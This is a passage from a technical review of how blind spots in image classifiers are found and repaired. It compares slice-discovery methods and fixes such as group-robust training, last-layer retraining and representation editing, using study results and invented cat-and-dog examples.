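PlaneSpot comes last here, although it came first in all three of Plumb and colleagues' experiments. The difference probably has several causes. MCSD's developers gave every method CLIP embeddings, which suit Domino better than PlaneSpot. Each classifier has only one planted blind spot, so PlaneSpot doesn't benefit from handling multiple blind spots better than Domino does. Looking at ten pictures also doesn't measure how much of a blind spot a method covers. In both cases, the developers of the winning method ran the comparison.

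The same researchers object that a benchmark with planted slices gives no credit for finding patterns that its labels don't record. They propose judging a slice by its compactness, the average number of each picture's nearest neighbours that are also in the slice. This needs no labels for the groups, but it measures only whether the pictures are alike. In their own results on chest X-rays of ill patients, PlaneSpot's slice was the second most compact of the four, but the classifier was hardly less accurate on it (42.8%) than on all ill patients (45.5%).

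Looking only at a slice's most typical pictures can also be misleading. *CB-SLICE* measured what share of pictures belonged to the known failure, both among a slice's ten most typical pictures and in the whole slice. For a standard network that classifies birds, 53% of the typical pictures in Domino's best-matching slices were from the right group, but only 5% of all the pictures in those slices were. A person who looked at the top of such a slice might describe the failure correctly, but the slice's error rate would mostly reflect other pictures. On celebrity faces, the figures were much closer, at 61% and 49%.

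Domino might have done better with its usual 25 slices. An automatic rule set the number between 2 and 20, and slices tend to be more mixed when there are fewer of them. Spotlight never got above 25% for the typical pictures on any dataset, although it had found 79% of the blind spots in SpotCheck's drawings. Each dataset had only two known failures, and the researchers judged CB-SLICE's other groups just by looking at examples, so its false discovery rate is unknown.

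Together, these comparisons favour Domino over PlaneSpot and Spotlight for photographs when the developer has no known blind spots to tune the methods on. Domino was first or second among the three in every test on photographs. But the rankings change too much to justify relying on any one method.

### Newer studies with people

*ASAP* (2026), a more recent study, supports the finding that people often see different things. Its participants used a visual tool to look for patterns in AI-generated images that a model had misclassified. They consistently picked out obvious patterns, such as riders on horses, but differed on finer ones.

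Obvious failures can also make a tool look better than it is. *From Attribution to Action* (2026) reports a study of activation steering, which changes a model's answer by adjusting its internal components. Every participant corrected both planted failures, one caused by text written across the image and the other by gender bias. One person fixed the text problem after four attempts without identifying either the problem or the component responsible. The researchers warn that the success rate may not hold for subtler failures.

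Chen and colleagues asked four practitioners to compare HiBug2 with the team's earlier system, and all four preferred HiBug2 on every criterion. One criterion partly measured whether the descriptions matched the failures the practitioners expected. A practitioner who expects trouble with dark pictures could therefore rate "dark pictures" highly even if the classifier handles them well.

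## Repairing the model with what was found

Once new pictures confirm that a classifier fails on white dogs, a developer can change the training data, the training objective, the final layer or the learned representation. The developer can also keep the classifier as it is and change how people use it.

| What changes | Example for the white dogs | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Add pictures of white dogs and retrain | New pictures with correct labels |
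| Training objective | Train for the group with the highest loss | Training pictures sorted into groups |
| Final layer | Work out again how much colour and shape count | A small set with equal numbers from each group |
| Representation | Remove colour from the embedding | Access to the network's internals |
| Use | Send white dogs to a person | A way to recognise white dogs |

Some gaps will remain after any repair. Sohoni and colleagues distinguish groups that a model classifies badly because they were rare in training from groups that are inherently hard because they look too much like another class. Jain and colleagues created a hard group by adding random noise to a tenth of ImageNet's training pictures and half of the test pictures. Their method detected the noise as a pattern in the errors, but they didn't attempt a repair because they didn't expect adding more such pictures or giving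 them more weight in training to help. If the labels are wrong, the developer should correct them before trying anything else.

### Adding pictures

A developer can select suitable pictures from an existing pool, retrieve them from the web or generate them. More data of any kind usually helps a classifier, so a fair test compares the targeted pictures with the same number of random ones. In AdaVision's fine-tuning experiment, general web pictures produced more than half of the gain.

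Jain and colleagues made this comparison on their 20 broad categories, after removing 75% of one subtype's training pictures from each category. They had set aside 40% of the original training pictures as a pool, and added 100 pictures per category from it.

| Pictures added | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 69.6% |
| Random | 71.2% |
| Those with the lowest confidence | 71.6% |
| Those their method scored as hardest | 72.0% |

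Random pictures account for two-thirds of the overall gain. The repair was meant to help the rare subtypes, and the selected pictures helped them more than random or low-confidence pictures did. The method needs labels because it learns a separate direction for each class, and this pool already had them. With an unlabelled pool, people would have to label pictures before the method could choose among them.

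Chen and colleagues ran a similar test with HiBug2, which tags the pictures in a pool and picks those that match the slices where the model performs worst. They added about 500 pictures for classifying bears, 1,240 for estimating people's poses and 500 for detecting objects. The scores are averages over five runs.

| Task | Before | With random pictures | With HiBug2's pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
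| Classifying bears (accuracy) | 0.780 | 0.817 | 0.839 |
| Estimating poses (average precision) | 0.822 | 0.829 | 0.839 |
| Detecting objects (average precision) | 0.651 | 0.655 | 0.683 |

On the bears, random pictures produced nearly two-thirds of the gain, so HiBug2's selection added about 2 points. On object detection, random pictures produced almost no gain, so most of the improvement came from the selection. These scores cover the whole test set, so they don't show how much the weak slices improved.

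Retraining on generated pictures can improve a classifier's accuracy on one kind of picture but lower it overall. For a classifier of ten everyday classes, Jain and colleagues generated 100 pictures per class from captions such as "a photo of a white cat on the grass", then retrained the final layer on these and the original pictures. Accuracy on real pictures that resembled the captions rose more than it did with pictures generated from plain prompts. But overall accuracy fell from 79.1% to 77.8%. With plain prompts it fell to 78.4%, so most of the loss came from using generated pictures at all, perhaps because they look different from the real ones.

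Attenberg and colleagues warn that giving extra weight to a model's biggest mistakes can be catastrophic, citing outliers in linear regression as an example. The simplest regression fits a single number to the data, and the best number is the average. The average of nine 1s and one 11 is 2. Counting the 11 ten times raises the average to 6.3, which is far from every value in the data.

They also give boosting as a counterexample. This method trains a series of models, giving more weight to the examples that earlier ones got wrong, and has been very successful. Whether extra weight helps depends partly on what the errors are. If the 11 is a typing mistake, repeating it can only do harm, and the same is true of a mislabelled photograph. Mislabelling is a risk with pictures that people found by trying to fool a classifier, since raters in CATS4ML reached no clear verdict on 38% of the pairs.

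### Training for the worst-off group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all the training pictures, so a small group has little influence. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group-robust training for short, minimises the loss of whichever group is currently worst:

minimise over models: max_g [ (1 / n_g) · Σ_{i in g} loss_i ]

Here g is a group, n_g is the number of training pictures in it, and loss_i is the model's loss on picture i. Suppose a training set has 95 black dogs and 5 white dogs. One model has an average loss of 0.1 on the black dogs and 3.0 on the white dogs, which gives 0.245 overall. Another has a loss of 0.3 on both. The first model is better under the ordinary training objective, because 0.245 is less than 0.3, but the second is better under the group-robust objective, because its worst group has a loss of 0.3 instead of 3.0.

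Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) found in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* that this often fails with large neural networks. Such a network can fit every training picture almost perfectly, including the rare ones, perhaps by memorising them. The loss is then close to zero for every group, so further training can barely reduce it for the worst group. The network still does badly on new pictures from that group.

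To fix this, they kept the network from fitting the training pictures perfectly, either by penalizing large weights much more strongly or by ending the training early. They tested this on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto backgrounds of land or water, and on celebrity faces with blond or dark hair. The smallest groups were 56 waterbirds on land, out of 4,795 training pictures, and 1,387 blond men, out of 162,770. The table gives test accuracy.

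| Pictures and settings | Ordinary training: average | Ordinary training: worst group | Group-robust: average | Group-robust: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, standard | 97.3% | 60.0% | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Birds, strong penalty | 95.7% | 21.3% | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| Birds, early stopping | 93.8% | 6.7% | 93.2% | 86.0% |
| Faces, standard | 94.8% | 41.1% | 94.7% | 41.1% |
| Faces, strong penalty | 95.8% | 37.8% | 93.5% | 86.7% |
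| Faces, early stopping | 94.6% | 25.0% | 91.8% | 88.3% |

With standard settings, group-robust training helped on the bird dataset but made no difference on the face dataset. A strong regularization penalty without group-robust training made results worse, because a network that can't fit all the training data fails on the rare group first. Only using the two together worked well on both datasets.

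Small groups also lose more accuracy between training and testing. In the bird network with a strong penalty, the drop was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore suggest adding C / √n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training pictures in the group and C is a constant the developer tunes. This would add about C / 7.5 to the loss for the 56 waterbirds on land and C / 60 for a group of 3,600 pictures, so training would give small groups more weight.

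Perfect fitting probably also explains why Jain and colleagues gained little from a milder remedy, which was to double the weight of the training faces that their method flagged as hard for the classifier of old and young people. Accuracy rose from 56.8% to 59.0% for young men and from 54.2% to 56.8% for old women, but was still above 90% for the other two groups. Better detection of the groups would not have helped much, because the results were hardly better when they used the true group labels to choose which faces to weight (60.0% and 56.9%), and accuracy on old men fell from 90.4% to 87.2%.

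### Using discovered groups

Sagawa and colleagues knew which group each training picture belonged to. GEORGE instead uses the clusters it finds in the classifier's representation. Sohoni and colleagues tested it on the birds, the faces and a set of handwritten digits from which they had removed 95% of the 8s.

| Pictures | Worst group, ordinary | Worst group, GEORGE | Overall, ordinary | Overall, GEORGE |
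|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 63.3% | 76.2% | 97.3% | 95.7% |
| Digits | 93.9% | 95.7% | 98.7% | 98.1% |
| Faces | 40.3% | 53.7% | 95.7% | 94.6% |

Across four datasets, including one of skin lesions, GEORGE reduced the error on the worst group by 22% on average, compared with 51% for group-robust training with the true groups. On the faces, the quality of the clusters accounted for most of the gap between the two methods. Accuracy on the worst group was 89.3% with the true groups and 87.3% with clusters from BiT, an outside network that isolated blond men much better.

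The clusters don't have to be very pure to help, however. In the bird dataset, waterbirds on land made up only 19% of the cluster that matched them best, yet the worst group gained 13 points. Sohoni and colleagues gained another 7 points, reaching 83.3%, when they used a validation set in which the rare groups were more common to choose which version of the network to keep. That set needed no group labels. Collecting more images of white dogs for validation can therefore help even if there are too few to train on.

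GEORGE did not improve the skin-lesion classifier. The classifier's AUC on benign lesions that had needed a biopsy was 0.875 before and 0.876 after, while its overall AUC fell from 0.957 to 0.927. Training with the true groups didn't help either, which suggests that these lesions are inherently hard to classify. The overall AUC may have fallen partly because the classifier relied less on the misleading coloured patches.

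Group weighting has also worked for object detection. After confirming that detectors miss bicycles partly hidden by a person, *GH-ESD* searched the COCO training pictures for such bicycles and gave them more weight while fine-tuning a detector. Average precision on bicycles rose from 27.2 to 33.6, compared with 28.6 after ordinary fine-tuning on all the bicycle pictures. These figures cover all bicycles, so they don't show how much detection of the partly hidden ones improved or whether the detector got worse at other objects.

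### Retraining only the final layer

The final layer of a classifier turns the learned representation into scores, by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding up the results. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that ordinary training often teaches a network features of both the object and its background. The fault may then lie only in how much each feature counts. Their repair has three steps:

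1. Train the network in the ordinary way on all the data.
2. Collect a much smaller set in which every group is equally common.
3. Keep everything before the final layer fixed, and fit a new final layer on the small set.

For the cats and dogs, the small set would contain equal numbers of white cats, black cats, white dogs and black dogs. Colour would no longer predict the label, so the new layer would rely on shape. Suppose that the rule changes from 4 · colour + 1 · shape to

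cat score = 0.2 · colour + 3 · shape

The white dog has colour +1 and shape −1, so its score falls from 3 to −2.8, and the probability of "cat" falls from 0.95 to about 0.06.

| Picture (invented values) | Score before | Answer before | Score after | Answer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White cat | 5 | cat, 0.99 | 3.2 | cat, 0.96 |
| Black dog | −5 | dog, 0.99 | −3.2 | dog, 0.96 |
| White dog | 3 | cat, 0.95 (wrong) | −2.8 | dog, 0.94 |
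| Black cat | −3 | dog, 0.95 (wrong) | 2.8 | cat, 0.94 |
| Grey dog | 0.2 | cat, 0.55 (wrong) | −2.9 | dog, 0.95 |

The repair works because the network had already learned shape but gave it too little weight. If the network had kept only colour, a white dog and a white cat would have identical representations, and any final layer would give them the same output. Half of the white animals in the balanced set are cats and half are dogs, so the best the new layer could do is give each label a probability of 0.5. The confident errors would disappear, but the classifier would do no better than chance on white animals.

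Sohoni and colleagues' argument about separation doesn't rule out this case, because it shows only that the representation separates white dogs from black dogs. Repairing the model requires separating white dogs from white cats, which a representation containing only colour can't do.

In some networks, an earlier layer may still contain the missing feature. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, point out that networks sometimes discard important attributes before the final layer. They trained the new layer on features selected from all the layers, which significantly improved accuracy on the worst-performing group in several standard benchmarks. If no layer has learned shape, the developer has to train the whole network on pictures that require it.

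The method also needs the balanced set, which *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) describes as a small dataset unaffected by the misleading features. The original training pictures can't supply it if they contain no white dogs. Someone has to know which feature is misleading, then find pictures where that feature and its usual label don't occur together.

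### LADDER's repair

LADDER tries to avoid the group labels by using its own hypotheses. For each hypothesis, such as "the classifier relies on chest drains", it converts every held-out picture's similarity score into a probability that the attribute is present, and labels the attribute as present if the probability is above 0.5. It then builds a balanced set from these automatic labels and fine-tunes a separate final layer on it. For a new picture, it uses the layer whose hypothesis matches the picture best.

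Ghosh and colleagues compared this with the other repairs. The table gives accuracy on the worst group or, for medical images, on patients who lack the misleading feature.

| Pictures | Ordinary training | Group-robust training | Final layer retrained | LADDER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 69.1% | 87.1% | 88.2% | 91.4% |
| Faces | 62.2% | 88.1% | 87.1% | 88.9% |
| Collapsed lungs without a drain | 60.3% | 71.1% | 70.5% | 76.2% |
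| Breast cancers without calcifications | 69.8% | 72.3% | 71.2% | 76.4% |
| Other breast abnormalities without calcifications | 45.6% | 67.1% | 68.1% | 82.5% |

Retraining only the final layer did about as well as group-robust training, which changes the whole network. This supports the idea that the network had already learned most of the useful features. LADDER also changes only the final layer, so its higher scores suggest that the representations held more useful information than a single retrained layer had used.

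LADDER's repair lowers overall accuracy to 93.1% on the birds and 89.8% on the faces, compared with about 97% and 95% for ordinary training in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments. LADDER's way of choosing a final layer is odd. It picks the hypothesis whose attribute is most visible in the picture, although the errors occur on pictures that lack the attribute. A picture of a patient without a drain therefore won't necessarily be classified with the layer that LADDER balanced for drains.

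*GH-ESD* repeated part of this comparison ten times, using groups found by several discovery methods. It used LADDER's own repair method for LADDER's groups and fine-tuned one final layer for the others.

| Groups found by | Birds: worst group | Faces: worst group |
|---|---|---|
| GH-ESD | 90.4% | 88.2% |
| LADDER | 89.6% | 87.8% |
| Domino | 89.8% | 82.7% |
| FACTS | 88.9% | 60.0% |

On the bird images, the differences between methods are smaller than the variation between runs, so any of them would do. On the face images, the groups from FACTS, another method that clusters CLIP embeddings, gave a score no better than the 62.2% that Ghosh and colleagues report for ordinary training. A simple repair can therefore work well only if the groups are right.

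### Editing the representation

A classifier retrained on new examples may not learn the intended lesson. In *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*, Santurkar and colleagues (2021) explain that a classifier fine-tuned on pictures of cars with wooden wheels may still fail on trucks and scooters with wooden wheels. They instead edit the network to treat any wooden wheel as it would a standard one, which corrects its answers for all these vehicles at once.

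A single layer is enough to show how an edit of this kind can work. Suppose that the layer multiplies its input by a table of weights W. A standard wheel produces the output v, and a wooden wheel with input k produces some other output, W·k. The developer replaces W with

W_new = W + (v − W·k) · kᵀ / (kᵀ·k)

kᵀ is k written as a row instead of a column, so kᵀ·k is a single number. The wooden wheel now produces exactly v. For any other input x, the output changes by the same correction multiplied by (kᵀ·x) / (kᵀ·k), which measures how much x overlaps with k. An input with no overlap keeps its old output, but one that overlaps by half gets half the correction, whether or not it shows a wheel. An edit can therefore have side effects on anything the layer represents in a similar way.

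This kind of edit suits a feature that matters but looks unfamiliar. It would be wrong for the white dogs. If the network treated every white coat as a black one, it would correctly classify the invented white dog as a dog, but the white cat's score would fall from 5 to −3, so the network would classify the cat as a dog too.

Colour should count for nothing here, so the better remedy is to suppress it. If a vector u of length 1 points in the direction of the unwanted concept, the developer can remove that direction from every representation x:

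x_new = x − (x · u) · u

With colour as the first coordinate, u is (1, 0). The white dog at (1, −1) becomes (0, −1), and its score under the original rule becomes −1, which means "dog" with a confidence of 0.73. The white cat becomes (0, 1) and is still labelled "cat", also with a confidence of 0.73. Every label in the invented example is now right without retraining, though the classifier is less confident because it still gives shape a small weight.

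A developer could easily find the wrong direction by subtracting the average representation of black animals from that of white animals in the original training set. All the white animals there are cats and all the black ones are dogs, so the result, (0.71, 0.71), points equally towards "white" and "cat-shaped". The white dog has no component in that direction, so suppressing it leaves the dog's score at 3, and the dog is still classified as a "cat". The white cat moves to (0, 0) and gets a score of zero, so the classifier can no longer identify it. With equal numbers of all four kinds of animal, the same subtraction gives the correct direction, (1, 0). Suppression therefore needs the same kind of balanced set as retraining the final layer.

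Someone also has to decide whether the concept is misleading. Jain and colleagues found that an ImageNet classifier relies heavily on coat colour to recognise red wolves. Colour may be useful evidence for that species, so removing it could do more harm than good. The decision is easier for chest drains, because a drain is a treatment and not a sign of the disease.

### Working around a known failure

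A developer who can't repair a blind spot can still stop the classifier from answering there. Attenberg and colleagues point out that unknown unknowns, once found, become known unknowns that a firm can prepare for. The simplest way to prepare is to have the classifier abstain on any picture that fits the description of the blind spot and have a person label it instead.

This requires a way to recognise such pictures. In the earlier example of 1,000 dogs, 20 are white, and the classifier mislabels 18 of those and 98 of the others. The imperfect tagger marks 67 dogs as white, including 18 of the 20 that really are white. If people label those 67, the classifier's errors on white dogs fall from 18 to about 2. The error rate on the dogs it still labels falls only from 11.6% to 10.2%, because most of its errors were on other dogs.

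A confidence threshold would be much less efficient, because catching the invented white dog would mean sending people every picture scored at 0.95 or below.

Abstention makes sense for lesions that no known training method can teach a model to classify well, or while a developer is still testing a repair. It is less useful when the blind spot covers the cases that matter most. A classifier for collapsed lungs that abstained on every patient without a drain would mainly find lungs that doctors were already treating. Most healthy patients have no drain either, so radiologists would have to check nearly everyone.

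### When one repair causes another failure

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023), by Li, Evtimov and colleagues, reports that a classifier can rely on several shortcuts, and that fixing one can make it rely more on others. Ghosh and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that repairs aimed at the worst group can increase errors in other groups.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that the classifier also uses the background, from −1 (grass) to +1 (indoors):

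cat score = 4 · colour + 1 · shape + 1 · background

A developer adds many white dogs, all photographed on grass, and many black cats, all photographed indoors. Once these join the original white cats and black dogs, colour is no longer a reliable guide to the label, while the background predicts it perfectly in all the new pictures. Retraining might give

cat score = 0.2 · colour + 1 · shape + 4 · background

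| Picture | Score before | Answer before | Score after | Answer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White dog on grass | 2 | cat, 0.88 (wrong) | −4.8 | dog, 0.99 |
| White dog indoors | 4 | cat, 0.98 (wrong) | 3.2 | cat, 0.96 (wrong) |
| Black dog indoors | −4 | dog, 0.98 | 2.8 | cat, 0.94 (wrong) |

The repair has created a new blind spot, black dogs indoors, where the model's errors are as confident as the old ones. The repair would still look like a complete success if the developer tested it only on more white dogs on grass. Photographing the added animals against varied backgrounds would have prevented the new blind spot.

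Chen and colleagues measured a smaller effect of this kind. They fine-tuned their bear classifier on 20 pictures of white, sitting teddy bears, and its accuracy on such bears rose from 50.0% to 87.5%. Accuracy also rose from 84.0% to 86.2% on slices that shared a tag with this slice, but fell from 82.9% to 79.1% on slices that shared none. They suspect overfitting, which is likely after 20 passes through 20 similar pictures. Mixing in some of the original training pictures might have reduced the damage.

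### Checking the repaired classifier

A sound test of a repair starts with new pictures of the repaired group, chosen by what they show. Errors that a search returned are a poor test because they can misrepresent how the classifier performs on similar pictures, as Plumb and colleagues explain. Accuracy on discovered clusters can also mislead. After GEORGE's repair, accuracy was 70.8% on the worst cluster of faces but only 53.7% on the worst true group.

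The check also has to cover other groups, especially those that a new shortcut would hurt. For the white dogs, these include white cats, black cats and dogs in different settings. AdaVision used control topics for this.

Running the old and new versions on the same pictures makes small losses easier to detect, because only the pictures whose result changed matter. Suppose that among 300 pictures of other dogs, the new version gets 15 wrong that the old one got right, and 3 right that the old one got wrong. Accuracy on these pictures has then fallen by 4 percentage points. If the repair had made no real difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 130 tries.

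Overall accuracy shows the net effect of a repair, provided that the test pictures have the same mix as those the classifier will be used on. If 2% of the pictures show white dogs, raising accuracy on them by 70 points adds 1.4 points overall. A loss of 1.5 points on the other 98% cancels that gain. Whether the repair is worthwhile then depends on how much harm each error does, which accuracy doesn't measure.

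Finally, people need to search again. The repaired classifier makes different errors and may represent images differently, so the old list of groups may miss its new blind spots. A list that includes only white dogs, for example, would not reveal the errors on black dogs indoors. They should also record how confident the classifier is in its remaining errors, since a repair can help even where it doesn't correct the label. In Han and colleagues' retraining loop, the classifier became less confident in the errors it still made, which makes a person more likely to check them.
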